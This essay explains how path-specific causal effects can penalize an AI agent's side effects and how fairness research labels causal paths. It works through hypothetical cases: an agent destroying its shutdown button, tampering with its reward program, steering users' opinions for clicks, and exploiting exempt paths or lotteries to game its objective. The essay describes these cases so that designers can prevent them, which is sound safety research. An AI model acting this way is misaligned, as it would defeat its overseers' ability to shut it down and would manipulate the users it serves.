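Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Epidemiologists usually compare risks as ratios, and the standard ratio formula puts the intermediate's share of the effect in the first population at 22.8%, when the true share is 32.8%. Conversely, a pill that triples a woman's risk adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of that risk. Designers could sometimes remove an interaction by changing the scale, but the neighbours would still have the same damage to repair.

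### Giving the interaction its own term

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed keeping both effects in the forward direction and listing the interaction separately. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, presents the three-part version:

TE = NDE + NIE + INT,

INT = {E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(ā, M(a))]} − {E[Y(a, M(ā))] − E[Y(ā, M(ā))]}.

The interaction term measures how much the direct effect changes when the mediator moves from its default value to its new one. The water does 9 − 3 = 6 units of damage beside a loose bank and 2 beside a firm one, so the interaction term is 6 − 2 = 4. The total effect is then 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Critics of Pearl's identity dislike that it uses two opposite directions of change. Plečko argues that VanderWeele's result shows this is due to the interaction.

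VanderWeele also developed a four-part version, which measures the direct effect with the mediator fixed at a reference level, m*. Here, m* is a firm bank. The table uses the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* and the interpretations in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*.

| Component | Source of the damage | Calculation | Value |
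|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Neither mediation nor interaction | Y(a, m*) − Y(ā, m*) | 2 |
| Reference interaction | Interaction only | NDE minus the controlled direct effect | 0 |
| Mediated interaction | Mediation and interaction together | INT, as above | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Mediation only | NIE | 3 |

The reference interaction is 0 because the bank is firm when the pump is off. Suppose instead that a flood has already loosened the bank. Running the pump then raises the damage from 3 to 9. Of this increase of 6, 2 is the controlled direct effect and 4 is the reference interaction. The vibration adds nothing because the bank is already loose, so the whole increase comes through the water path. If the designers have exempted that path, the agent is not penalized for filling a field beside a bank it knows is failing.

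The choice of reference level is arbitrary, and changing it changes two of the components. With a loose bank as the reference, the controlled direct effect in the original example becomes 6 and the reference interaction becomes −4. The other two components and the total stay the same.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the mediated interaction can carry important clinical information, though they say statisticians often regard it as a nuisance. In the irrigation example, it is the extra damage that occurs because the agent both filled the field and loosened the bank.

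A separate term shows the disputed damage but doesn't settle who should be held responsible for it. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's book, lists several ways of recombining the four components. One of them, the "portion eliminated", is everything except the controlled direct effect. In this example it is 7, the damage that a firm bank would prevent. Another, the "portion attributable to interaction", is 4.

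An agent's objective needs a single number. If the objective penalizes the pure indirect effect and a fraction λ of the mediated interaction, the penalty for the bank is 3 + 4λ. With crops worth 4, the agent runs the pump only if λ is below one quarter, so the designers' choice of λ determines whether the field gets any water.

### Three rules for charging the agent

Setting λ = 0 penalizes the agent only for the damage the bank path does alone, while λ = 1 adds all of the interaction to the side effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives a compromise. Each path's share is the average damage it adds when the paths are switched on one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If the water comes first, it adds 2 and the bank then adds 7. If the bank comes first, it adds 3 and the water then adds 6. The averages are 4 for the water and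 5 for the bank, which corresponds to λ = ½.

The table shows what the agent would pay for loosening the bank under each rule.

| Damage function | Total effect | Bank path alone | Bank path with all interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2W + 3L | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2W + 3L + 4WL | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| WL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of W − L | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Larger of W and L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

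Counting all interaction as part of the side effect passes the quiet-pump test in every row, because the side effect then equals the damage that a quiet pump would avoid. It is also easy to calculate, as the total effect minus the effect along the task paths alone. Designers can therefore treat all excluded paths as a single group. If they instead attributed to each excluded path every interaction it takes part in, they would count some damage twice.

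The rule still has some odd consequences. When the damage is the absolute value of W − L, the agent receives a reward of 1 for loosening the bank. This is the right incentive in a narrow sense, since a quiet pump would cause a flood, but designers may not want to reward an agent for breaking things. When either path alone would cause the damage, the penalty for loosening the bank is 0. The water path is exempt, so the agent receives no penalty for the flood.

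The Shapley value's shares always add up to the exact total, which makes it attractive for dividing blame, but it works less well as an incentive. An agent that is charged 5 for the bank will refuse a quiet pump that costs 6, even though that pump would prevent 7 units of damage. The charge also depends on how finely the designers describe the task. Suppose they replace the single field with an upper and a lower field, each of which does 1 unit of damage when full, and the extra 4 units arise only if both are full and the bank is loose. Three paths now share the interaction, so the charge for the bank falls from 5 to 3 + 4/3, or about 4.3, although the pump does the same damage. The charge under λ = 1 is still 9 − 2 = 7.

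### More mediators and more agents

The number of possible divisions grows very quickly with the number of mediators. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, study how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass index and through a liver enzyme. If body mass index can also affect the enzyme, there are four paths: one through each mediator alone, one through both and one through neither. A researcher can measure the effect along each path with each of the other three switched on or off, so every path has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible effects.

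Choosing one version for each of the four paths gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these are guaranteed to equal the total effect, one for each order in which the paths can be switched on (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With n mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! ways to divide the total effect like this, which means 2 ways for one mediator and 40,320 for three. Daniel and colleagues consider it impractical to compare all the divisions even for three mediators.

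In earlier work, Albert and Nelson measured the effect of every path from the default and reported each one as a proportion of the sum of the effects. That sum does not always equal the total effect. In the irrigation example, this method would assign 60% to the bank, but that is 60% of the 5-unit sum, while the pump caused 9 units in total.

When several agents act over many steps, there are too many paths to examine one by one. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides an action's effect between the agents' later behaviour and the changes in their environment. In its main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overruled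 the AI and given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

Overruling the AI would have changed both the patient's condition and what the clinician and the AI did afterwards. The effect through their later actions alone is 0.374. To measure the rest, Triantafyllou and colleagues use an extension of Pearl's identity. They start from the scenario in which the clinician overruled the AI, and calculate how much of the benefit would disappear if the later actions stayed the same but the override itself had not affected the patient's condition. This loss is 0.446. They report the two parts as 45.6% and 54.4% of the total, and use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI.

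These percentages depend on the direction of each comparison. This procedure assigns any interaction to the patient's condition. Measuring the condition in the forward direction and the agents in reverse would assign the interaction to the agents instead, which might change the AI's share of the responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the two forward effects need not add up to the total, and give a counterexample from a grid-world simulation.

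### Testing for interaction

All of these rules agree if the paths do not interact. Plečko defines this condition using the structural causal model: the direct and indirect paths do not interact if the outcome function is a sum of two parts, one without the mediator and one without the action. They also do not interact if the action does not influence the mediator. A term such as 4WL is therefore not enough to show that the paths interact. If only floods loosened the bank, and the pump did not shake it, the damage function would be the same, but the pump would have no second path to interact with the first.

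Researchers rarely know the functions, so Plečko proposes estimating the interaction term from data and testing whether it differs from zero. If the term is not significant, the analyst drops it and reports a simpler division. In simulations with 500 to 8,000 samples, the tests became more powerful with more samples but still missed some interactions at 8,000. Plečko also applied them to ten real datasets and detected interaction between direct and indirect effects in several, including US census data on sex and income.

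A non-zero interaction term shows that the paths interact, but they can also interact when the term is zero. Plečko gives an example in which the interaction is 1 in one half of the population and −1 in the other, so the average is zero. An analyst would detect the interaction only by testing the two halves separately. Kaufman and colleagues similarly point out that opposite interactions in different individuals could cancel, making the direct effect look the same at every level of the intermediate.

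Dropping a small interaction term is reasonable in a readable summary of a dataset, but it is riskier as a rule for penalizing an agent. If damage occurs only when both paths are active, failing to detect the interaction sets the penalty to zero. An agent that can tell the two halves of the population apart could also act mainly in the half where the combination is harmful, while a penalty based on the average would treat the paths as independent.

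### Weinberger's reply

Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that path-specific effects are not independent contributions to a total, because each is defined for a particular change. In a model, the effect of changing a person's race from black to white need not mirror the effect of changing it from white to black, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous. On this view, 3 and 7 are correct answers to two different questions about the bank, and no formula could give the bank a single true share of the 9 units.

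The paper also raises the question of whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects, and the same question arises for side effects. When Y = WL, the path through the bank exists, but its effect from the pump-off default is 0. Designers who object to the agent shaking the bank at all would forbid the path whatever its measured effect, while those who care only about damage have to choose which comparison to use when measuring the effect.

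Weinberger's reply removes the apparent paradox, but it also limits what designers can expect from a charge on side effects. They might want it to do two things:

- leave the task alone, so that the charge does not depend on how much water the agent delivers;
- reflect the full damage, so that loosening the bank costs the agent whatever damage the loosening actually adds.

Loosening the bank adds 3 + 4W units of damage, which depends on the amount of water. No charge can meet both requirements unless the interaction is zero, however the interaction is divided.

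The conflict affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent can deliver any amount of water W from 0 to 1, and the pump shakes the bank equally at every setting. If the agent is penalized only for the bank path, the penalty is 3 however much water it delivers, so once the pump is running, the agent delivers as much as it can. If the agent is also penalized for all of the interaction, the penalty is 3 + 4W and the crops are worth 4W. Extra water adds as much to the penalty as to the value of the crops, so the agent has no reason to deliver any.

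Some designers would welcome that caution, because water beside a loose bank is more dangerous. But they would then be discouraging the task itself under some conditions, even though they had labelled the water path exempt. If they want the agent to water the field regardless, they have to accept that it will be penalized too little for the damage the bank and the water do together.

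## Choosing which paths belong to the task

Before any of these calculations, someone has to decide that the water route belongs to the task and the bank route does not. If the designers swapped the two labels by mistake, the same formulas would penalize the agent for wetting the field but not for shaking the river bank. The labels have to come from a judgement about what the agent should do and how.

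### Labels depend on the variables drawn

An arrow in a causal graph can stand for a whole chain of causes. In the irrigation model without interaction, Y = 2W + 3L, designers who have never measured the bank could leave out L and draw an arrow straight from the pump to the damage. The function becomes Y = 2W + 3A, and the new arrow carries the same 3 units of damage as the old chain. Designers could also add a variable for vibration between the pump and the bank, which would split one arrow into two without changing any of the numbers.

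The designers can't label paths differently when a single arrow represents them all, even if the paths deserve different labels. For example, if the designers replace the field and the bank with a single variable for the state of the site, one path carries all 5 units of damage, and they can only exempt all of it or none.

Adding detail to the causal graph can also lead designers to reconsider which effects belong to the task. Suppose a hydrologist finds that, of the 2 units of damage from the water, 1 comes from water standing in the neighbours' cellars and 1 from fertiliser that the water washes off the field. Designers who exempted the arrow from the field to the damage now see two paths, and they may decide that washing away fertiliser is not part of the job. The penalty for running the pump then rises from 3 to 4, although the pump does exactly what it did before.

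A causal graph is detailed enough for labeling paths as task or excluded only if no single arrow represents both kinds of path. Designers can check this for the mechanisms they know about.

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms have the same problem. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified graph that spares the analyst from drawing every arrow by sorting variables into four groups: a protected attribute such as race, an outcome, the mediators between them, and confounders, which are associated with the attribute without being effects of it. One example is a hypothetical lawsuit over COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. The judge rules that predictions may use a defendant's age, prior offences and degree of charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Prior and juvenile offences are both mediators,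 and age and gender are both confounders. The analysts have one estimate for all the mediators together (5.3 percentage points) and one for all the confounders (4.3 points), so they must split both groups to apply the ruling.

### One variable with needed and unneeded effects

Suppose the water that irrigates the crops also dissolves salt in the soil and carries it into a neighbour's well. The paths to the crops and to the well both run through the field water. If designers label variables, they have to call the field water either part of the task, which exempts the salt contamination, or off limits, which rules out irrigation. They need to label the arrows leaving the field water instead, so that only the arrow to the crops belongs to the task.

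Pearl's definition allows this because it selects arrows, and Farquhar and colleagues also specify the permitted part of a graph by its arrows. But some sets of paths cannot be selected by their arrows alone. Suppose water enters the field from sprinklers and a leaking pipe, and reaches the neighbours' land as both run-off and seepage, making four paths. If the designers exempt only the run-off from the sprinklers, the other three paths together use every arrow in the graph, so selecting their arrows also selects the exempt path. The designers can still measure the effect of the exempt path alone and subtract it from the total, which counts all the interaction as part of the side effect.

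The idea of an effect that a task needs is also ambiguous. It could mean an effect that helps bring about the goal, or one that nobody can avoid while pursuing it. When someone makes an omelette, the broken eggs are both. Salt in the well is only the second, since it does nothing for the crops but always comes with the water when farmers use the present equipment.

The choice of which paths belong to the task changes what the agent does. Suppose irrigating a field produces crops worth 4 but sends salt into a well, doing damage of 2, and a drain costing 1 would keep the salt out. If the designers leave the salt path out of the task, the damage counts against the agent, so it installs the drain, because 4 − 1 is more than 4 − 2. If they exempt the salt as unavoidable, the agent saves the money and the well turns salty. Including only the paths that help bring about the goal therefore gives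 the agent a reason to look for cleaner methods. The drawback is that if the damage were 5 and no drain existed, the agent would leave the field dry.

### Consequences of a finished task

A patient cured by a medical agent may live another forty years, and everything he does in that time is an effect of the cure. The designers have to decide whether those effects count as part of the task.

If no effects of the cure are exempt and the penalty applies to every change from a default in which the patient dies, the agent is penalized for each job he takes and each child he has. It could reduce the penalty by leaving him ill, or by curing him and then keeping him from doing much. Penalizing only harm is better but still leads to choices few hospitals would want. If a cured patient who drives will cause a little harm to other road users on average, an agent with one dose left and two equally sick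 patients will give it to the one without a car.

Exempting every path that runs through the cure is safer than it sounds if the cure variable has only two values, cured and not cured. Any two treatments that work set it to the same value, so they have identical effects along the exempt paths, and the exemption gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. If one of them also causes addiction, that effect runs along a separate path and the agent is penalized for it. But if the designers use a broader variable, such as the patient's condition after treatment, that variable includes the addiction, and the addiction's consequences become exempt too.

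Exempting every effect that passes through the task variable can permit serious harm, even when that variable is defined narrowly. Suppose an agent is told to restore power to a district, and a repair crew is still handling the line. All the harm to the crew would come from the power being on, which is the outcome the agent was told to achieve, so a blanket exemption gives it no reason to wait.

Neither answer works for every case, so the designers have to sort the consequences. One rule would hold the agent responsible only up to the point where another person makes a free choice. The cured patient decides for himself whether to drive carelessly, whereas the repair crew has no decision to make between the switch and the shock. This rule separates the two examples well, but it would work poorly for a system that recommends posts, because its users choose what to click and the worry is that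 the system influences those choices.

### Listing the permitted paths or the forbidden ones

Designers can list the task paths and exclude everything else, or list the forbidden paths and allow everything else. The two methods give the same result unless someone has forgotten a path, leaving it off both lists.

Suppose the pump also makes noise that keeps the neighbours awake, which nobody anticipated, and this raises the total damage from 5 units to 6. Designers who listed the water as the task path subtract its 2 units from the total and penalize the agent for the remaining 4. This penalty includes the noise, even though the designers don't know where the extra unit came from. Designers who listed the bank as the forbidden path penalize the agent only for the bank's 3 units, so they leave out the noise.

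Listing the task paths still does not catch every omission. If nobody knows about the salt, its damage is counted among the exempt effects of the field water, and the agent is not penalized for it under either list. Neither list helps with damage that nobody measures. Listing task paths has an advantage only when a forgotten path bypasses the exempt variables and ends in an outcome the designers record.

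When designers use a list of task paths to decide which rewards count, the agent gets no credit for useful paths they forgot to list. Suppose the irrigation agent discovers that covering the soil with straw keeps it moist with half the water. If the list includes only the path from the pump through the field water to the crops, the agent gets no credit for the straw. Penalties for damage don't have this drawback, because a forgotten path that does no damage adds nothing to the penalty. Designers therefore have a reason to list permitted paths when penalizing damage, and to consider listing forbidden paths when restricting rewards. Farquhar and colleagues list forbidden paths by labeling certain parts of the world as delicate state and removing the paths through them. In their simulated recommender, they forbid paths through users' preferences but still let the system earn reward by making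 users more loyal.

### Fair and unfair paths

Path labelling is most developed in research on discrimination, where a protected attribute takes the place of the action and a decision about a person takes the place of the outcome. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the idea that it may be acceptable for an attribute to influence a decision along some paths but not others. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which paths are impermissible depends on the domain and what the variables mean.

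The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants. Gender could affect admission directly, or through the department an applicant chose, since some departments were harder to get into. The original analysis treated the direct path as unfair and the path through the department as fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) states that calling the path through the department fair assumes applicants choose their department freely. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects could accept the same graph and numbers and still call that path unfair.

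In US law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 supports two theories of employment discrimination, which resemble the two kinds of list. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in the decision. In causal terms this is a direct effect, so the theory forbids one particular path. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. This theory treats every path as suspect until the employer justifies it, and an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity if it comes from criteria relevant to the job.

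Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply this scheme in *PopResume* to AI systems that score job applications. They built 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and tested eight models on them. They label the paths through education and work experience as business necessity, and the paths through name and address as redlining. The term "redlining" comes from banks and insurers that refused to serve certain neighbourhoods, which let them use location as a stand-in for race. Splitting the effects revealed patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons between groups had missed.

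Yu and colleagues call their sorting "one plausible operationalization". An employer who needs staff to arrive at short notice might argue that an address is relevant to the job. Researchers also disagree about where location belongs in the graph. In *PopResume*, an address is a mediator, so it lies on a causal path from race or gender to the score. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives a zip code as an example of a confounder, which the protected attribute does not influence. On that reading, the association through location is not part of the attribute's total effect.

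### How much an exempt path may carry

In that paper, Plečko and Bareinboim represent business necessity as a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each path a decision-maker may use. If every entry is 0, the predictions must be independent of the protected attribute, and if every entry is 1, they should reflect everything the attribute indicates about the real outcome. Most possible strings fall between these extremes. Social consensus and legal requirements usually determine the entries.

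Later work on unfair paths adds a condition for exempt paths. The attribute's effect on the prediction along an exempt path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. For example, if men and women differ in relevant experience, a prediction of job performance may reflect the difference that experience actually makes, but not exaggerate it.

A decision rule can easily exaggerate an existing difference between groups. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has been hiring 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company trains a model to predict these rates accurately, then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. It now hires every man and no women, so a gap of 2 percentage points has become a gap of 100. The paper distinguishes weak business necessity, which permits the original difference along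 a path but not the amplification, from strong business necessity, which permits both. If a court only declares a path acceptable, it leaves open whether the amplification is permitted too.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) shows how an unfair effect can move onto a fair path. A model is trained to predict the scores of human reviewers, who give degrees in mathematics and statistics the same score of 5 but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. The model's only input is the degree. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. The most accurate prediction is therefore 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for a mathematician and 4.4 for a statistician.

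An auditor might call the path from gender through degree to score fair, because a degree is reasonable to consider. The effect along this path was 0 in the reviewers' scores, since both degrees were worth 5. It is 0.72 in the model's scores, because women are 60 percentage points less likely to have the degree that scores 1.2 points more. The overall gap between men and women has shrunk from 2 points to 0.72, so someone comparing only the averages would think the model had only improved matters.

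Ashurst and colleagues recommend comparing the effect along each path before and after training and treating an increase as a warning that the variable on the path has become a proxy for the protected attribute. They also caution that when a method forces the effect along unfair paths to zero, the model can recover some of its accuracy by passing the same bias through a path that the designers consider fair.

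An agent can exploit an exempt path in a similar way. Suppose the irrigation agent can open a gate instead of running the pump. The gate does not shake the bank, but it lets in three times as much water as the crops need, so the damage through the water is 6. The crops are worth 4 either way. With the water path exempt, the pump still scores 1 and the gate scores 4. The agent therefore opens the gate, and the total damage rises from 5 to 6.

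A limit on the exemption would prevent this. If the designers exempt only the 2 units of damage that come from the water the crops need, the agent is penalized for the remaining 4 units when it opens the gate. Opening the gate then yields 0, so the agent goes back to the pump. This limit corresponds to Plečko and Bareinboim's condition on exempt paths, but it is harder to apply because the designers of an agent have to work out how much damage a reasonable way of doing the task would cause, whereas a hiring model can be compared with real outcomes.

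Legal practice also considers whether a less harmful method exists. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) explain in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that a defence of business necessity fails if a less discriminatory practice would be equally useful. They calculate how much accuracy a model loses when its designers close each path, and note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted such a loss as part of a justification. Designers of agents could similarly compute how much performance an agent would lose if they excluded each path. They would still have to decide whether avoiding the harm justifies the loss, since a harmful method such as theft can also be efficient.

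### When an attribute cannot be separated from its effects

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) raises a more basic objection to path labelling. To test whether an employer treated a Black applicant fairly, the causal method compares him with a hypothetical white version of himself, with the change in race affecting his other characteristics along the chosen paths. In the essay's example, Jamal has a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 from the same school, a 3.9 after an adjustment for that school's gap between Black and white students, or a 3.82 from a mostly white school nearby. Each adjustment rests on a real statistic, and the causal facts don't show which Greg is the right comparison.

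The essay attributes this difficulty to the nature of race. On a constructivist view, being Black in the United States is inseparable from a history of disadvantage and from how institutions treat Black people. An analyst then cannot change race on its own while choosing which of its consequences to keep.

Another objection is that labelling paths is circular. If the labels lead to a verdict that people find unjust, they will change the labels, so the moral judgement comes first and the causal analysis adds little. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover what is fair by drawing a graph, but less so for someone who wants a rule for future cases. Once people have settled on labels by considering a few familiar cases, they can apply them to cases they have not yet judged, which they could not do with a list of approved outcomes.

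The objection about separability is weaker for an agent's action than for race, because it is clear what it would mean for an agent to leave a pump off. It still applies to some mediators, such as the opinions that a recommender should earn no reward for changing. An interest in political posts consists partly of political opinions, so there may be no definite answer to what the user would click on with the new interests and the old opinions.

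### From protected attributes to open-ended actions

Research on discrimination has to deal with non-causal associations that an agent's designers can avoid. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a company that hires only on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religion has no causal effect on hiring, but believers are hired less often, and a court has to decide whether that association is acceptable. Designers don't have to make this decision if they measure what happens when they set an agent's action in a model, because the intervention removes such associations.

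Labelling is also harder for agents because their actions are open-ended. An auditor can sort every item on a résumé, but an agent can create mediators that did not exist when the designers wrote the labels. It might water the field by diverting a stream that nobody had included in the graph. The loss to people downstream would count against the agent only if the designers had listed the task paths, rather than the side-effect paths, and had included those people in their measure of damage.

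An agent also differs from a person's race or gender in that an agent maximizing an objective will tend to find whichever exempt path increases that objective most. The model that learned to penalize statisticians is a closer comparison, because training had optimized it. Ashurst and colleagues could find the problem by calculating one effect in a graph with a handful of variables, but the corresponding check for an agent would have to cover each new kind of action it discovers.

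The timing also differs. Courts usually decide which paths count as a business necessity after someone has complained, with evidence about a particular practice and lawyers arguing both sides. An agent needs its labels before it acts, and the people it harms may never find out why their well has turned salty. Designers could borrow part of the legal procedure by having the agent submit its plan for review whenever the model predicts a large effect along an unlabelled path. The reviewers would then rule on a specific case, as a judge does, but they would see the case only if the model included that path.

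## Training an agent on the effects along permitted paths only

Designers can score a recommender's posts as though the posts had no effect on users' opinions, to stop the recommender from gaining clicks by changing those opinions. An early proposal of this kind, from 2016, concerned a shutdown button and did not use the vocabulary of path-specific effects.

### Drawing the action twice

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalized an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome, and B a channel through which A can influence C. For example, C might be the agent's reward signal and B the program that calculates it. An agent that ignores effects through B has no reason to rewrite the program.

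The formula uses two probability distributions over actions, d and d′:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

One action, A, comes from d and determines the channel, B. A separate action, A′, comes from d′ and, together with B, determines the outcome, C. The formula averages the outcome's utility, U(C), over all the draws. An agent choosing d′ cannot change the channel, because A′ has no influence on B.

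However, the agent has only one way of behaving, so d and d′ should be the same. Taylor therefore calls d optimal if no d′ gives a higher value of v_d than d does. Such a d is a fixed point, because it is a best response to the channel it produces. A Nash equilibrium has the same structure, and a standard theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists.

Taylor illustrates this with a game in which the agent has four actions. The utility is the number of paperclips if the shutdown button is not pressed. If it is pressed, the utility mainly rewards shutting down.

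| Action | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | State of the button after this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 0 | 10 | Unpressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Pressed |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Unpressed |

An ordinary agent destroys the button, because that yields 9 and the other actions yield 0, 5 and 0. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down immediately or always destroys the button, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would score higher. If it always makes 10 paperclips or always presses the button, the button is pressed, and shutting down immediately would score higher.

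The only solution is to randomize between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. Suppose the agent makes paperclips with probability q, so that the button is also pressed with probability q. Shutting down then scores 10q and making paperclips scores 10(1 − q). Both score 5 when q is one half, which is the only value that makes them equal. Pressing the button would score 2.5 and destroying it would score 4.5, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it.

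The agent never gets the score of 5, though. If it shuts down, the button is unpressed, and if it makes paperclips, the button is pressed, so the real utility is 0 either way. An agent that pressed the button would have earned 5. The rule removes the incentive to control the button by having the agent plan as if the button didn't respond to its actions, even though the real button does.

### Ignoring evidence about the channel

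Another objection came up in the discussion of Taylor's post. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5.

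Taylor's formula takes the button from a separate draw, in which the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent saw. A paperclip therefore always scores 1.5 and a staple 1, so the agent makes paperclips every time and earns 1.5 on average.

The formula makes signs of a coming shutdown irrelevant to the agent. This is arguably what its designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button, but they would probably like the agent to notice that people are about to shut it down and to leave its work in a safe state, without trying to influence their decision.

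A nested counterfactual avoids this problem because it keeps the background variables fixed, so the coin lands the same way under the default action as under the real one. The agent's action has no effect on the button in this game, so the button keeps its actual value, and an agent that sees heads makes a paperclip. The designers need a more detailed causal model for this, because they have to know what would have happened with the same coin flip under another action.

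Another 2016 post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests determining the channel with an action distribution that the designers choose in advance, so that the agent no longer has to find a fixed point. A reply to the post points out that the chosen distribution may not resemble what the agent actually does. If it consists of random actions, which give humans no reason to press the shutdown button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and won't check.

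A later comment describes a way to exploit the proposal. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button if the ticket loses. An agent that assumes the button is unpressed can then infer that it won. The exploit depends on treating the button as an observation. Taylor's formula instead intervenes on the button, which cuts its link to the lottery and leaves the agent's chance of winning unchanged.

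### Delicate state and the path-specific objective

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z, such as a user's political opinions. Delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

They give several reasons why a reward might be hard to write. There may be no accepted ranking of the possible values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe it. The law may forbid aiming for a particular value, as with the market price of an asset. The reward may also be hard to enforce. If Z is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program may also remove the punishment for altering it.

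Leaving Z out of the reward function does not solve the problem, because Z still influences things the function rewards (for example, opinions influence clicks).

The path-specific objective instead scores the agent using a causal graph with some arrows removed. In the full graph, the agent's action and the current state influence the next robust state, the next delicate state and the reward at each step. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into the delicate state from both the action and the robust state. If they removed only the arrows from the action, the agent could still influence a user's opinions indirectly, for instance through what the user's friends are reading. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still takes account of the opinions a user already has.

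To define the objective for one decision, the designers choose which arrows to keep, a default action ā, and a policy that the agent will follow at later steps. Fixing the later policy turns the later decisions into ordinary variables. The objective for a candidate action a is its path-specific effect on the total reward U along the remaining arrows. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this equals

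U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā),

where Z(ā) is the whole future course of the delicate state under the default action. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which action is best. The designers can therefore simulate the default action, record the delicate state at each step, simulate the candidate action with those recorded values in place of the real ones, and add up the reward. This is the natural direct effect with the delicate state as the mediator, extended over many steps.

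Suppose, in an invented example, that a user clicks on cooking posts 60% of the time and political posts 50% of the time, and that one political post today would raise the chance of a click on politics tomorrow to 90%. Over two days, starting with politics yields an expected 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks and starting with cooking yields 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so an ordinary agent starts with politics. If the default action leaves the user's interests unchanged, the path-specific score for starting with politics is only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, because tomorrow's best post is still a cooking post. Starting with cooking still scores 1.2, so an agent trained on this score starts with cooking.

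The objective removes the instrumental control incentive on the delicate state Z. An agent has such an incentive on a variable when its utility, under an optimal policy, depends on its influence over that variable. This is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, and removing the arrows into Z breaks every such path.

### Three ways to set the default

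The designers have to estimate what the delicate state would have been under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues propose three methods:

- Simulate a trusted policy from the current state and record how the delicate state develops. They consider this the most principled method, but it requires a good simulator of the whole system.
- Write a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve by itself, such as a slow drift in a user's interests.
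- Hold the delicate state at a fixed value, such as its value at the start. This is easiest, and reasonable if the state would not have changed much.

Under any method, the estimate must not depend on anything the action influences. If a recommender estimated a user's default opinions from what the user clicked on after seeing its posts, it could raise its score by changing those clicks, and the incentive to influence the user would return. The estimate also should not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would not apply.

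Several earlier designs are special cases with a particular default. In decoupled approval, for example, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took, so the default is a new sample from the agent's policy, much as in Taylor's formula. Other designs judge an agent by a frozen model of its user's preferences, which amounts to using a fixed state as the default. Farquhar and colleagues also count as special cases the Olah–Taylor proposal, which mostly concerned single decisions, and designs that compute what the reward function would have been without the agent's influence.

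The choice of default also determines whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives for agents whose users change their minds. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the designers record his preferences, an agent that treats them as fixed will keep showing him the theories. If Bob later loses interest by chance, the agent will go on showing them and draw him back in, an effect Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Designers could avoid this case by updating the fixed preferences at every step, since the agent would then respond to Bob's change of mind.

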